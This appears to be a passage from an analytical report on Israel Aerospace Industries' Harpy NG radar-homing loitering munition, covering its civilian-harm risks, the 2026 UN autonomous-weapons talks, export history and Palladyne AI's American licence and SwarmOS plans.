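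A munition that receives a civil radar's signal will not necessarily attack the radar. A seeker that recognises particular military radars would ignore it, but one that accepts any strong signal in the band might attack. Better discrimination would help most in this case, and the missing information about the seeker matters most here. The crew could also reduce the risk by keeping the assigned area away from civil radars, whose positions are usually known.

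Even a munition that recognised every type of radar perfectly might not be able to tell whether a civil radar was a lawful target. If an air force uses a civil radar to track enemy aircraft, the radar may become a lawful target for as long as that use lasts. The ICRC's working paper distinguishes objects like this, which are military because of their use, from objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and military radars. A civil radar's signal might be exactly the same whether or not the military is receiving its data. A person might know the difference from other intelligence, but the munition would have only the signal. The safest instruction would therefore be never to attack civil radars, although this would spare some that the enemy's military is using.

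### A military radar moved beside a hospital

In the third case, the seeker works correctly. The crew launches an NG at an area where the only radars are in open country. During the three-hour flight out, a mobile radar moves next to a hospital and starts transmitting. The radar is the right type and inside the area, so the munition attacks.

The radar is still a military target, but the attack may now be unlawful if the expected harm to patients and staff is excessive. The attacker must still make that judgement even though the defenders parked the radar next to the hospital. The operator of a Green Dragon or a Harop would see the surroundings, and the Green Dragon's operator could abort the dive. The NG's seeker receives radio signals and would presumably not detect the hospital. The 15 kg warhead is small, but it could still kill people if it exploded next to a ward.

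Unlike a better seeker, better planning could help here if the crew can exclude the ground around every known hospital. It would not protect a field hospital set up that morning or a column of refugees. Such changes become more likely the longer the munition stays in the air, so this case is the strongest support for the argument about longer flights. A radar truck averaging 40 km/h could move up to 120 km during the outward flight alone.

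Singapore's delegate said in the September debate that a state can determine only the intended or expected circumstances of an attack, because the operator can't control the weather or the enemy's actions. This is true of any weapon that takes time to arrive, including an ordinary cruise missile. But the NG's crew may also not know where it will strike, and in that case they can't check the place for civilians beforehand.

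### The UN talks and a weapon limited to radars

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus. The convention's expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The report affirms the need for human judgement and control but is not binding.

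A conference in November was supposed to decide what came next. Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel, IAI's home country, opposed them. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the parties settled on "elaborate" on 21 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the result as two more years of discussion without a commitment to binding rules. So at the end of 2026, no treaty specifically restricted weapons like the NG, though the general laws of war applied.

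The December 2025 draft rules would probably allow the NG. They prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For other autonomous weapons, they call for limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The NG attacks one type of target in an assigned area, its fuel limits the duration, and it can strike only once because the strike destroys it. The draft also calls for timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct mechanism. A munition that crashes in a preset area could satisfy this without a recall function.

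A later draft may have been stricter. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarises it as requiring the "ability to deactivate or neutralize" the weapon. If this means a person must be able to do this in flight, the NG as publicly described would not meet the requirement. Türkiye told the group that human control should not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, a reading that would suit the NG.

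The ICRC wants tougher rules than the draft contained, but its main proposals would not rule out an anti-radar weapon either. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, a demand that ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) repeated in December. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, because these are much less likely to have become civilian by the time of the strike. Its working paper lists military radars among such objects. This covers the NG's intended targets, though an attack on a civil radar would break the rule even if the enemy were using it. The ICRC's reasoning is less relevant to the hospital case, where the radar's military status never changes and the danger is to the people nearby.

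Testing requirements might affect the NG more than limits on its targets would. Under the December 2025 text, states should review any modification that significantly affects how an existing autonomous weapon identifies and selects targets. A new seeker with wider frequency coverage fits that description closely, so a state buying the NG could not simply rely on an earlier review of the original. The ICRC also supported a requirement that such weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which could have pushed buyers to ask IAI how the seeker classifies emitters and how often it is wrong. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the group removed those four terms from the final text after Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes.

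## Marketing, buyers and the American licence

IAI treats the absence of an operator as a selling point. In its October 2025 brochure, it calls the Harpy "fully autonomous" and "Fire and Forget", with the sensor and the weapon in one aircraft. An enemy has no control link to jam, and nobody has to watch a camera picture for hours. The buyer also needs less reconnaissance, because crews can launch the weapon without prior intelligence on the target's location. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Aerospace Industries, Palladyne AI to team up to sell Harpy, Harop* presents launching this way as giving crews flexibility. Palladyne AI, the American licensee, adds that the Harpy can operate where satellite navigation is unavailable. An air force that can already track mobile radars closely would gain less from these features.

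### From a new seeker to a combat record

IAI's pitch has changed since the launch. The company issued its launch announcement on 15 February 2016, the day before Defense Mirror's *IAI Unveils Two Loitering Weapons At Singapore Airshow 2016* (2016) appeared. IAI used the announcement to explain why air forces needed a new Harpy and what it had changed. The word "autonomous" appeared only once, for the original Harpy. IAI said that the Harpy and Harop had sold "extensively worldwide" but made no claim about combat. The only executive quoted, Boaz Levy, talked mainly about infantry and special forces, the customers for the Green Dragon.

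The first highlight in the 2025 brochure is "Remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat". IAI no longer describes the weapon as new or compares it with an earlier model. This is partly to be expected after nine years on sale. Wars in which IAI's customers used its loitering munitions had also probably made combat experience a better selling point than a wider frequency range.

The claim of combat success is impossible to check, because the brochure names no war, user or number of radars destroyed. Two years earlier, when it announced new contracts in November 2023, IAI called the Harop "combat proven" but described the Harpy NG only as "more advanced" than the original. IAI would normally have mentioned a good combat record for the NG there, although a customer's wish for secrecy could explain the omission.

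### Who has bought the Harpy

When IAI launched the Harpy NG in 2016, Defense Update listed India, South Korea, Chile, Turkey and China as foreign users of the Harpy, alongside Israel's own forces. These countries must have bought the original, since the NG was new. The online weapons database Deagel lists 68 Harpys for India and adds Azerbaijan to the users, but omits Chile and Turkey. Deagel is a weak source because it treats the Harpy and the Harpy NG as one weapon and dates its entry into service to 2006, more than ten years too late.

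No published sale names the Harpy NG. The most likely candidates are two contracts, worth $145 million together, that IAI announced in November 2023. IAI said that two countries had ordered "long range loitering munitions", a family it listed as the Harpy NG, Harop and Mini Harpy, but it did not identify the countries or the model. The Israeli business newspaper CTech noted the omission in *Israeli 'kamikaze' drones in high demand amidst Gaza war*, and Shephard News' *Israel Aerospace Industries signs two loitering munitions deals* (2023) also describes the systems as unspecified. One or both countries may have bought the NG, but the announcement is equally consistent with two orders for the Harop.

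IAI's announcement also mentioned an earlier long-range order in 2023, probably Estonia's. Fiorenza (2023) reported for the defence publisher Janes that Estonia had agreed in May to pay over €100 million. The Estonian procurement agency showed a mock-up of a Mini Harpy at the signing, and IAI sent out photographs of the Mini Harpy and the Harop. Estonia said the purchase would increase its "indirect fire capabilities". That phrase does not fit a weapon that can attack only radars well, so the order is unlikely to include the NG. Shephard News lists the purchase as the Rotem, a much smaller IAI munition, but this conflicts with the joint announcement by IAI and the Estonian agency.

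| Buyer | Reported purchase | Evidence that it was the Harpy NG |
|---|---|---|
| China | Harpy, 1994, about $55 million | None: too early |
| South Korea | 100 Harpys, 1997, about $50 million: Flight International | None: too early |
| India, Chile, Turkey | Harpy, before the 2016 launch: Defense Update | None: too early |
| Two customers in Asia | Naval and ground-launched Harop, about 2021: Shephard News | None: contracts for the Harop |
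| Estonia | Long-range munitions, 2023, over €100 million: Fiorenza | None: IAI and Estonia showed other models |
| Two unnamed countries | Long-range munitions, 2023, $145 million: IAI | Possible: IAI lists the NG in the family |

IAI sometimes names the model while withholding the customer's name, as it did with the Harop contracts of about 2021. Secrecy about the model may matter more to a buyer of the NG than to a Harop buyer, because an enemy that knows a country owns a radar-homing munition, and roughly which frequencies it covers, can plan when to switch off its own radars.

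### China's attempt to upgrade its Harpys

The best-known Harpy export was to China, and the later upgrade caused more trouble than the original sale. Israel sold China the weapon in 1994 for about $55 million, enough to buy about 110 munitions at the price South Korea paid three years later. In 2004 China sent its Harpys back to Israel for an upgrade under contract. The United States feared that China would use them against Taiwanese and American forces in a war, so it demanded that Israel seize the munitions and cancel the contract.

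Israel replied that the Harpy was its own design and contained no American-made subsystems. The claim of an Israeli design fits poorly with the account that IAI bought the plans from Kentron, but a South African design would not have given Washington a claim over the weapon either. The absence of American subsystems matters more, because a country's legal power over another country's arms exports usually depends on those arms containing its technology.

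The United States also had leverage through the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which produced the F-35 combat aircraft. Israel was a security partner in the programme but lost that status during the dispute. China had paid for the munitions, and Israel returned them in 2005, but American pressure prevented the upgrade. On 6 November that year, Israel announced that it was back in the programme.

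The 2004 contract predates the Harpy NG, so it is not evidence of the NG's sales. But Washington would have at least as much reason to object to the NG, because its seeker covers more radars and its airframe stays up longer. A sale to China therefore seems very unlikely, and IAI probably has to consider American views about other buyers too.

### Combat use by Azerbaijan and India

After describing the Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy, The Jerusalem Post wrote in June 2026 that Azerbaijan and India had recently used "the systems" in battle. It did not specify which ones.

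The evidence suggests that Azerbaijan has the Harop rather than the Harpy. Airport Technology describes the Harop in its account of the 2020 war, and four years earlier Defense Update had listed Azerbaijan as a user of the Harop but not the Harpy. Only Deagel's list suggests that Azerbaijan has the Harpy.

India's use of the Harpy is harder to establish because India also owns the Harop. On 8 May 2025, during four days of fighting with Pakistan, India's defence ministry said that its forces had attacked air defence radars and systems in several places and neutralised one at Lahore. It did not name the weapon. Pakistan's military said it had shot down Israeli-made Harops, while Indian news reports variously credited the Harop and the Harpy. The targets would have suited either weapon, as Azerbaijan had already used the Harop against air defences.

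Wreckage might not settle the matter either, because the two munitions share an airframe and an observer could easily mistake a crashed NG for a Harop. The Harop's camera also produces footage that its user can release as proof of a hit. The NG has no reported camera, so its successful strikes would leave less public evidence. This is a reason not to read too much into the lack of a documented case, but it doesn't support IAI's claim of "unmatched" success.

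### The agreement with Palladyne AI

On 8 June 2026, IAI and the American company Palladyne AI announced that Palladyne would make the Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy and sell them to the US Defense Department. According to their joint press release (Palladyne AI, 2026), Palladyne has exclusive American production and marketing rights. It will adapt the munitions to American requirements and make components and subsystems in the United States. IAI will provide engineering support and "key subsystems".

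The companies did not identify those subsystems. The seeker is an obvious candidate, since competitors would find it the hardest part to copy. Palladyne AI's chief executive, Ben Wolff, said in Breaking Defense's *Palladyne AI partners with IAI to bring Israeli Harpy, Harop drones* that nobody else had perfected the detection of intermittent radars on an aircraft of this size. If IAI keeps the seeker to itself, the American Harpy will depend on Israel for its most important part.

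Palladyne AI only entered manufacturing in autumn 2025, through a series of acquisitions. Wolff recalled that IAI first responded by asking what an AI company knew about manufacturing. The companies refer to the licensed munition only as "Harpy", but the licence almost certainly covers the NG, because Breaking Defense cites flights of up to nine hours.

The press release blurs the differences between the Harpy and the Harop. The companies claim that both have "proven unparalleled effectiveness" against air defences, and list radar sites, missile launchers and command centres as targets. Only the Harop can find a launcher or command centre that is not transmitting. Wolff also says that IAI's systems have been used in real combat for decades, but that record belongs mostly to the Harop, so it does not show how well the Harpy works.

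Wolff called the Israeli weapons "fairly exquisite" and told Breaking Defense, "It's not a Shahed", referring to Iran's mass-produced attack drone. General Carlson, by contrast, had in mind a cheap, mass-launched weapon in 1999.

### The Army's Long Range Precision Munition

Palladyne AI's first intended sale was to the US Army's Long Range Precision Munition (LRPM) programme, for a weapon that can attack integrated air defences from more than 100 km away. HigherGov's *LRPM Launched Effects* (2026) reproduces the Army's notice, first posted on 7 January. The Army expected to spend $100–200 million on 200 to 600 prototypes, sign an agreement in October 2026 and receive deliveries between June 2027 and September 2031. It could then award the same company a production contract without another competition.

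The mission seems similar to the Harpy's, but the Army did not ask for an anti-radiation weapon. Wolff acknowledged this to Breaking Defense and said that Palladyne AI would offer the radar seeker even though it went beyond the stated requirements. He said that somebody might or might not be interested.

According to the notice, the Army planned to supply its own designs for the warhead, seeker and guidance system, and wanted a contractor to fit them to an existing drone. According to HigherGov, the seeker is infrared. A Harpy rebuilt to this specification would keep its airframe and engine but lose the radar-homing seeker that distinguishes it. Palladyne AI would have to persuade the Army to add a second seeker or change its plan.

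Size and price could also count against the Harpy NG. The Army wanted to launch the LRPM from a dispenser for ground vehicles and helicopters, and a 160 kg drone with a 3 m wing seems a poor fit for a helicopter. The Mini Harpy is far smaller, but Palladyne AI gives its range as about 100 km, and the Army wanted more than that. On price, $100 million for 200 prototypes comes to $500,000 each, and $200 million for 600 comes to about $330,000 each, including integration and testing. South Korea paid roughly $500,000 for each original Harpy in 1997, before almost three decades of inflation.

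The Army also had a working LRPM before Palladyne AI announced its licence. The U.S. Army's *RESPONSIBLE SPEED* records the first launch of the Altius 700 drone in a December 2023 demonstration, and the Army's July 2024 decision to develop the LRPM by rapid prototyping. In May 2026, soldiers fired five LRPMs during an exercise in Morocco, two in one simultaneous strike and three in another. Ames (2026), in *The U.S. Army’s PAE Fires Demonstrates Autonomy*, describes the weapon as an Altius 700 carrying the government's payload, with a range of over 290 km. Ames expects the Army to begin fielding it by the end of 2027.

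The January notice still allowed contractors to propose their own drone, so the Altius had not formally won. But a competitor would have little time before fielding to replace a drone that soldiers had already fired successfully. Defense Daily's *Army Plans October LRPM Prototype Award To Build Hundreds Of Lethal Launched* also gave October as the planned award date. It is not publicly clear whether the Army kept to that date or which company it chose.

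Palladyne AI was also looking at other opportunities. Wolff expected to apply to at least five funded programmes within a year, although some were still budget lines that the Pentagon had not yet turned into formal programmes. A programme for a radar-homing weapon would suit the Harpy much better than the LRPM does.

### SwarmOS

Palladyne AI also plans to offer the munitions with SwarmOS, its software for coordinating groups of machines. Wolff told Breaking Defense that SwarmOS would let Harpys and Harops share sensor data with each other and with other aircraft, ground vehicles and control consoles. He said it could run on the munitions' existing hardware after straightforward software work, though connecting it to older military software would take more effort.

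Sharing data could help considerably against radars that transmit for only a few seconds. A Harpy can measure the direction of a signal, and two Harpys some distance apart could combine their measurements to estimate the radar's position before it shuts down. A group could also divide up the targets so that several munitions do not dive at the same radar. Both uses are plausible, but Palladyne AI has yet to show that SwarmOS can do either on a Harpy.

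Wolff's statement about existing hardware is easier to accept for the Harop, which already has a satellite link, than for the Harpy NG. Munitions need a radio to exchange data, and IAI's published descriptions of the Harpy NG do not mention one. A Harpy that only listens gives an enemy's receivers little to detect, but if a radio were added or activated, transmitting to its neighbours could reveal its position. An enemy could also jam the link, and the munition would then presumably have to work alone.

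The OECD's AI incident monitor classified the agreement as an "AI Hazard". Its entry, *Palladyne AI and IAI Partner to Produce AI-Enabled Loitering Munitions*, treats the existing munitions as AI systems because they search for and attack targets independently. The entry is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official views. It does not distinguish the additional software, which is the AI that Palladyne AI advertises, from the Harpy's much older ability to attack radars without an operator.

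SwarmOS might give people more control over the weapon. If a console can exchange data with a Harpy in flight, an operator could in principle call off its attack, a capability IAI has never advertised for the NG. In the press release, Palladyne AI says its technology supports "human-on-the-loop" decisions, in which a person supervises the machine and can intervene. It does not say whether an American Harpy would have this function, or whether it would wait for a person's approval before diving.
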